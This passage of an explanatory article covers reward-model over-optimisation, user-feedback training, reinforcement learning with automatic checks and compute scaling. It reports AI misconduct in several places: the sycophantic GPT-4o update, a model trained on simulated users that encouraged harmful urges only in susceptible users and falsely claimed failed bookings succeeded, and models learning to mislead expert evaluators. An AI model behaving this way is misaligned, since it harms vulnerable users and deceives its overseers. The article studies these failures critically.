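| 12 | 144 | 0.62 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 25 | 625 | −0.55 |

At a distance of 20.1, all the training has achieved nothing, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

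A bigger reward model helps. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. In the example, cutting β to 0.08 moves the peak out to 15.6 and raises it to 1.25. Training on four times as many comparisons also did much better, but four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one. In these experiments, the KL penalty only stopped the model earlier on the same curve, without raising the peak.

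One example shows how quality can fall when a reward model has more answers to choose from. A language model wrote many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. Out of ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the large model scored at 0.48. Out of a hundred, it picked an answer about the swirling air in a tornado, which it overrated at 0.90 and the large model scored at −0.34.

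Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the model producing answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

These results are from 2022, but later work has mostly confirmed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Combining several reward models helps only partly because, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), they share some failures.

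Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the final quality, if the constants stayed the same. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds on a small language model. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, but for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

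It is also hard to tell in advance which judge will train the best model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had language models judge pairs of stories and used the verdicts to train other models to write stories. A larger reference model then rated the writers. With one judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered directly produced better writers in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers had trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not explain the worse results.

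Even the reference model's ratings are doubtful. One of the better writing models began 94% of its stories with the same line at the point in training when the reference model rated them highest.

### The GPT-4o update

In all of these experiments, a larger model defined what counted as good. Real users' approval is an imperfect standard, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

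OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering one two points higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the ratings, the honest answer wins by 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. The ratings may still be useful on most other requests.

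OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to favour a model trained to earn a thumbs-up. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call".

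OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

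### Learning whom to manipulate

The updated GPT-4o flattered people so openly that OpenAI noticed within days, but a model that misbehaves with only a few users is harder to catch.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their urges. The model learned to recognise that 2% from clues in their background and encouraged their urges, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

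This behaviour earns the most approval because treating the two groups differently pleases both. It also barely shows up in averages. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with susceptible users, and a standard test may contain none of the clues that trigger the behaviour. On published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored the same as before training.

In another setting, when a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour increase in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the therapy setting, it persisted even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

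Models simulated the users, and the researchers designed some of those users to be exploitable. So the experiment can show what this kind of training does if such people exist, but not how common they are.

### A small model that trains itself every night

Over-optimisation happens within a single training run. A model that keeps learning while in use faces a further risk, because mistakes from each night's training affect its work the next day.

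Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed 127 runs of this kind, some of them a year long. Most used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which shopped for simulated users on WebShop, a test built from real product listings. It attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night it trained a small set of extra parameters on the attempts that some judge had accepted as good. These are the average scores out of 100 on held-out tasks after two weeks:

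| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The self-judging models had reached 55 and 45 by day 7, then lost most of their gains. Kongsilp ran the version that received user feedback five times, for a full year each, and it never recovered. Its final scores averaged 5, and three of them were zero. A single year-long run judged by true outcomes finished at 61. The model in that run had also trained only on its own output, the practice behind model collapse, so that practice alone doesn't explain the decline.

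Kongsilp then had a separate, frozen model judge users' reactions. The results depended on how well it told politeness from approval. One version mistook messages such as "thank you so much for trying" for praise. In three of the five runs with that version, the models trained on one to three of these misjudged failures on the first night, and their scores dropped to between 0 and 3 the next day. The models had mostly stopped buying anything.

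A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs judged by true outcomes, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

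Across 97 of the two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, since a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night is better evidence because every run starts from about the same level. Of 20 runs that used the separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or above, and the exception never learned from anything.

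These were tiny models with simulated users, and they mostly learned to complete a purchase. Three polite messages wouldn't ruin a model trained on millions of conversations at once. But if users routinely thank a model when it fails, those failures will make up the same share of the examples it learns from, however many conversations there are.

### What users can't judge

A user's reaction can't contain information the user doesn't have. Someone who asks for a tax calculation or a medical explanation may not know whether it is right, and can be as thankful for a confident mistake as for a correct answer.

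Adding users removes random errors but not shared ones. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of picking the better answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a persuasive mistake cuts each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

Kongsilp found something close to the second case in simulated customer service, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. Before training, airline customers seemed satisfied after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. This may be partly because refusing a request was sometimes the right answer. When models were trained on such reactions, 80% of the examples they learned from were failures. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of the test tasks before this training and 4% after it. Training it on true outcomes instead also lowered its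 score, to 13%, so bad feedback probably wasn't the only cause.

Skilled judges have the same problem. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers hired experts to check computer programs and answers about long texts. The researchers could establish independently whether each was correct. Williams and colleagues summarise the result by saying that RLHF can teach models to mislead the people evaluating them.

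One reply is that judging is often easier than producing. Someone who can't write a program can see that it crashes, though probably not that it leaks passwords. Gao and colleagues' results give this some support, because a reward model with only 12 million parameters improved a language model 500 times its size before over-optimisation set in. However, the reward model had been trained on the choices of a much larger judging model. Better judging models also continue to help. When Raychev and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter judging model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the best rating of a 4-billion-parameter writing model rose from 1,488 to 1,719. They say their results don't settle whether judging is easier.

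Instead of user opinions, developers can also train on outcomes, such as whether a purchase matched the request or an edit survived in the code. Kongsilp's shopping runs are strong evidence that this works, since the models that learned from true outcomes improved the most and kept their gains. But training on outcomes can still be too narrow. In customer service, about three-quarters of the successful attempts came from airline tasks. The larger model improved on those, from 28% to 35%, but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised.

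A third proposal is to have models help the judges. Before training, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove conversations that looked harmful. This often reduced the harm and stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Kongsilp's improved reader mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. That corrects misreadings of what users mean, but it can't reveal a failure that the user never noticed. Neither experiment tested the more ambitious idea, in which a model points out possible errors and a person decides.

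User feedback is therefore good for teaching a model what people want. It can show which instructions the model missed, what format users prefer, and whether a result worked, if users can check it. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on users' follow-up messages, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. But its score on the MMLU-Pro exam stayed at about 58%, and its score on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

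Feedback can also give a model knowledge it lacks, as when a specialist corrects a fact. But the developer then has to know which users to believe, and user approval can't reliably teach a model to do work that no user can check.

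## Reinforcement learning against automatic checks

A program can check some kinds of work. Developers can use tests for code, or known answers to maths problems, to score a model's many attempts at each problem and reinforce the successful ones. People still have to supply the problems and the checks, but they don't have to write out solutions. The model produces the text it learns from, so compute replaces most of the human writing.

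### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the clearest public account. In it, the Chinese company DeepSeek describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, the developers took a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions. They told it to write its reasoning and then an answer. A program rewarded it for correct answers and for putting both parts in the right places. The developers avoided reward models here because they had seen language models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

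The training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage" that compares its score r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model gets two of eight attempts right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Successes count for more when they are rarer, so if only one attempt in 16 is correct, it gets about +3.87 and each failure gets about −0.26.

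GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. It caps the credit for making an attempt more likely and, like RLHF, subtracts a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward covered only the answer and the format. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the training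 compute at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining the same model.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one success. With a 1% chance, about 15% do. With a chance of one in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 attempts to get one success. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer.

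### Where the problems come from

Mathematics problems with known answers are easy to mark, but the supply of good ones is limited, and developers want models that can do other things. They now train models in "environments", pieces of software that contain a task, the tools for doing it and a program that scores the result.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that sell environments to AI developers. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, and many of their figures are outside estimates. Most suppliers have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Anthropic apparently buys from more than a dozen of them, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall.

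Coding tasks are in the greatest demand, and SWE-rebench, a public collection of them, shows how developers can extract them automatically. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 30,000 GitHub projects and kept those that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A model then worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests before and after the human fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, and every test that failed had to pass after it. That left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 pull requests.

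Developers can create more tasks by breaking working code. In SWE-smith, a model inserts bugs into existing programs, and a bug becomes a task if it makes at least one test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying failed startups to make more environments from their private code.

Suppliers build copies of websites such as DoorDash so that models can practise using a computer to place orders and make bookings. Kourabi and Patel put the price at about $20,000 per site and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Two hundred sites would cost $4 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Specialist tasks take more labour. Doctors, lawyers and people in finance design them, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them, usually on contracts of at least three months.

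So this kind of training has its own data shortage. Developers could use a web that already existed, but someone has to build most environments from scratch. Developers can pay for more environments, though, and a coding task remains useful after four repetitions because the model writes different attempts each time. It stops being useful when the model can reliably solve it.

### How the gains scale with compute

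Khatri and colleagues, many of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure what extra compute buys. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, making repeated passes, and tested it on 1,000 they had held back. Its success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

R₀ is the success rate before training and R_max is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_half is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's best recipe, s was about 2. At that value, twice C_half brings 80% of the possible gain, three times brings 90%, and ten times brings 99%, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

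The curve predicted later results well. In the longest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results from the next 50,000 followed it closely.

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. In one comparison, doing the calculations in the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, has 17 billion active parameters and beat the smaller model's best result with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. But a larger model needs more pretraining and, by the Chinchilla law, more text. Khatri and colleagues didn't test how far a steady supply of new problems would raise the ceiling, which matters more for developers who are buying environments.

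*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings grow predictably with compute, as they do in pretraining. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a fitted curve predicts later training depends on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more pessimistic argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compares how much information a model can learn from each kind of training. Late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens ends in a single score, right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. That is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent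 whose attempts take a million tokens, it is 3 million times less. If the model has a 1% chance of success, an attempt provides 0.08 bits on average.

By this measure, the correctness scores for all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.67 megabytes, which is less than many phone photographs. Yet training on those scores multiplied its AIME score by five. Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn and don't measure how useful that information is. Learning whether a solution works is probably more useful to a model than learning the exact wording of a forum comment. Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt by giving partial credit.

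Less than a megabyte of information is too little to contain much mathematics, but it is enough for a model to learn which of its existing habits work. This suggests that the ability came largely from what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published charts. o1's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% when the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford such increases at first because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. Once it costs as much as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the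 whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before cheap scaling ended.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these slopes come from a few points on charts with missing numbers. It also cites Khatri and colleagues' recipe, whose curve was more than twice as steep as plain GRPO's, though at much smaller scales. Better recipes and more varied environments since o1 have probably improved the returns. Reinforcement learning has also enabled some tasks that the earlier models couldn't do with any amount of computation, so the two uses of computation aren't fully interchangeable.

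Ord's two arguments support each other less than they seem to. If each attempt yields a thousandth as much information, every gain should take a thousand times as much compute. On a chart where each step along the compute axis is a tenfold increase, that would shift the line but not flatten it. Attempts that get longer during training would flatten it somewhat. The 10,000-fold figure is best treated as a rough estimate from two early models.

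### New ability or better odds

The small amount of information in the scores has fed a dispute. Some researchers think this training gives models new abilities, and others think it makes them more reliable at things they could already do. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of success:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@256, or a similar metric, to measure which problems a model can solve at all.

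Training can raise the score on one attempt while lowering the score on many. Here is a made-up test with two problems:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate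 run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

The trained models could solve almost no problems that the original models couldn't. The original models also gave high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, although that analysis covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training selects among solutions the original model could already produce. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its original at every k they tried.

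One objection is that a model given many attempts may reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school word problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Coding problems are harder to pass by luck and showed the same pattern, so guessing doesn't explain the result.

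But the training runs may have been too short or too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Khatri and colleagues report that the trained model found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. According to Cheng and colleagues, such large gains generally appear where the original model rarely succeeded. ProRL also kept the model close to a reference copy, occasionally reset that copy, and took steps to keep the outputs varied. These measures may have prevented some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw.

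Cheng and colleagues got both results from the same training run. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps. On maths tests, pass@1 mostly rose and pass@1024 mostly fell. On the BoxNet puzzle, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one coding test.

They also compared the strategies that the original and trained models used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts per question from each model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time has a 72%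 chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

Here is how the main experiments differ:

| Experiment | Models | Training | Success with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion parameters | Mostly existing models trained on one subject | Usually fell below the original model's |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | Long run on mixed tasks, with steps to preserve variety | Rose, mainly where the original was weak |
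| Cheng and colleagues | 12 and 14 billion | 200 steps on mathematics, with or without code | Fell on most maths tests, rose on BoxNet |

Several other papers from 2026 examine which problems a model learns to solve during training and which it loses the ability to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had been able to solve no longer were, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's. Training on problems it already solved more often could lower pass@256.

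In apparent contradiction, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training helps when the correct answer is already the model's most common one and does harm when it is present but rare. This may be because ordinary training mixes easy and hard problems, and frequent success on the easy ones makes the model less likely to try the unusual approaches that the hard ones need. If so, developers could avoid part of the harm by choosing problems more carefully.

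Even a rise in pass@256 doesn't settle whether the training adds new abilities. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school word problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still think the training only sharpened existing knowledge, partly because the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake got no clearer. That explanation is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems the model could already solve within 256 attempts, but it fits the 2.4-point gain less well, because by Yue and colleagues' test that gain would count as new problems solved.

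On long tasks, a gain in reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000, and even with 256 attempts it has less than a 1% chance of success. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will finish 37% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a task it almost never finished before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument, which seems to be the best way to reconcile the two sides. A model might also keep improving this way, since practice on short problems can raise its success rate on long ones enough for GRPO to learn from them.

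For most users, pass@1 matters more than pass@256. Someone who asks for legal advice gets one answer and has no program to pick the best of 256. For tasks that have a good checker, a user could run the original model repeatedly, but that takes 256 times as much compute.

Pretraining still seems to decide much of what is possible. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on records of human chess and then used reinforcement learning to improve their play. Models with more pretraining did better when given many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way past the original model's limits that raised both pass@1 and pass@256. A teacher helped with problems near or beyond those limits, and reinforcement learning then consolidated what the model had learned. But the teacher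 has to know more than the model, so a leading developer would need human experts as teachers.

### Beyond checkable fields

The evidence so far is mixed on whether practice in mathematics and code makes models better at other subjects. If it made them better at everything, developers could ignore the lack of automatic checks elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many tests in other subjects, one model improved and the other got worse. Adding coding problems improved coding but not every other subject.

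Their explanation is that training changes which strategies the model prefers. A preference for checking every case might help with a planning problem but hurt on a question that needs quick recall. Whether the change helps depends on the new task and on the strategies the model favored before training. This explanation fits their results, but they tested it in a simplified mathematical model and didn't show that it happens inside a real network.

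Reinforcement learning and imitating worked solutions both had side effects, but imitation generally hurt performance in other subjects more. The Gemma model trained by imitation got worse on every test outside mathematics, possibly because a Qwen model had written the solutions.

DeepSeek's experience also shows the limits of transfer. R1-Zero was strong at mathematics and code, but it mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. For the finished R1, the developers added examples of conversation and writing, and used reward models for requests that a program couldn't check. They used the reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because R1 started exploiting them in longer training. Training on reasoning could run for thousands of steps without that restriction.

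Ord expects this kind of training to produce deep but narrow ability. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, he recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing systems were superhuman at the games they practised, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody chose, and he doubts reinforcement learning will do the same. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because language models start with far more general knowledge than those systems had. Still, developers are acting as if he were right by paying for separate environments in accounting, medicine and chip design.

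That approach may work well enough without much transfer. Kourabi and Patel describe GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from over 1,000 tasks in 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or designing slides. In January 2026, expert judges rated the work of the best model, GPT-5.2, as good as or better than a human expert's about 71% of the time. Very few of these tasks have a single correct answer, but by then the companies had been training on office work scored with checklists that experts wrote. The result is therefore better evidence for buying environments than for transfer from mathematics. Models can also over-optimise for a checklist, as they do for a reward model.

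Slow feedback is harder to overcome by spending more money. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues that AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics. Cancer research needs experiments on living things, which can take years. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts had required a one-week laboratory experiment, the training would have taken about 102 years, even with a thousand experiments running at a time. Developers could get quicker answers from a simulation, but the model would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

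## What compute has bought and what changes of design have bought

Repeated passes over the same text, training on rewritten text and reinforcement learning all use extra compute to make up for the shortage of human writing. How far they can go depends on how much more compute developers can get. It also matters how much past improvement came from compute and how much came from better designs and methods.

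### Where the compute goes

The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The world's stock of AI chips has been growing more slowly. Stanford HAI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which I/O delays and other overheads typically leave perhaps 40% for training. On those assumptions, all the world's AI chips could repeat Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 hours. A run that used up the stock of human text would need 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take the same chips 12 weeks.

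Each developer has only a fraction of these chips and uses only part of that fraction for final training runs. According to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which covers experiments and final runs, rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

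Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training in a final training run. Reinforcement learning then made extra post-training much more worthwhile, and Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pretraining compute in eight months. After that, it can't grow much faster than total training compute.

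Users compete for the same chips, and big models are expensive to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $5 for GPT-4o, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

Each new generation of GPT used to take about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, as the news site Transformer points out in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and OpenAI had to train it across several clusters because no single one was big enough. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

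In a simplified example from Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5's performance after only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a much cheaper run.

OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't have enough time, compute for experiments or problems to train on. Reinforcement learning requires a model to make huge numbers of attempts, which are slower and more expensive with a bigger model. Anthropic was already ahead in coding, which added to the time pressure. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, but its explanation is consistent with pretraining still working.

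Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once post-training was no longer a small part of total compute. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it has stopped disclosing most of the relevant figures, so the forecast is hard to check.

### How long compute can keep growing

The largest training runs look unlikely to keep growing fivefold a year until mid-2030. At that rate, the largest run would by then use about 3,000 times Grok 4's compute, or 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

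The most obvious problem is money. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million and that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 35% a year. The 2030 run would therefore cost about $350 billion. *Tom's Hardware* reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, so a single training run would cost nearly half that total.

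Power is an equally tight limit. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to New York state's peak demand. Their capacity grew about 2.65-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Five more years at that rate would take it to roughly 3,900 gigawatts, or 125 times the state's peak demand. More efficient chips help only a little, since the best ones do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, a gain of 26% a year.

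TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI processors, so a disruption there would affect every developer at once. Three manufacturers dominate the market for the fast memory these processors use.

Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer, but this has an economic limit. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A training run longer than about nine months should produce a worse model than a shorter run started later with better chips and methods. The trend reaches that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

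Slower growth is easier to imagine. If the compute used in the largest runs grew only 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of chips does, the largest run in mid-2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still 400 times as much as Grok 4, and cost about $44 billion. Using all of that compute for pretraining, at 20 tokens per parameter, would require about 800 trillion tokens, far more than the estimated stock of human text. More compute therefore makes the text shortage worse unless much of it is used for something other than pretraining.

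### Compute beside the Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare compute with ability, researchers need a measure of ability that works for both old and new models. Individual benchmarks don't, because old models score near zero on the hard ones and new models score near 100% on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale with this formula:

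score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is the one that turns reward differences into preferences in RLHF. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the researchers could fit all the values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Here are some of the results:

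| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method on a different scale. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on it, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and about 126 for GPT-4.

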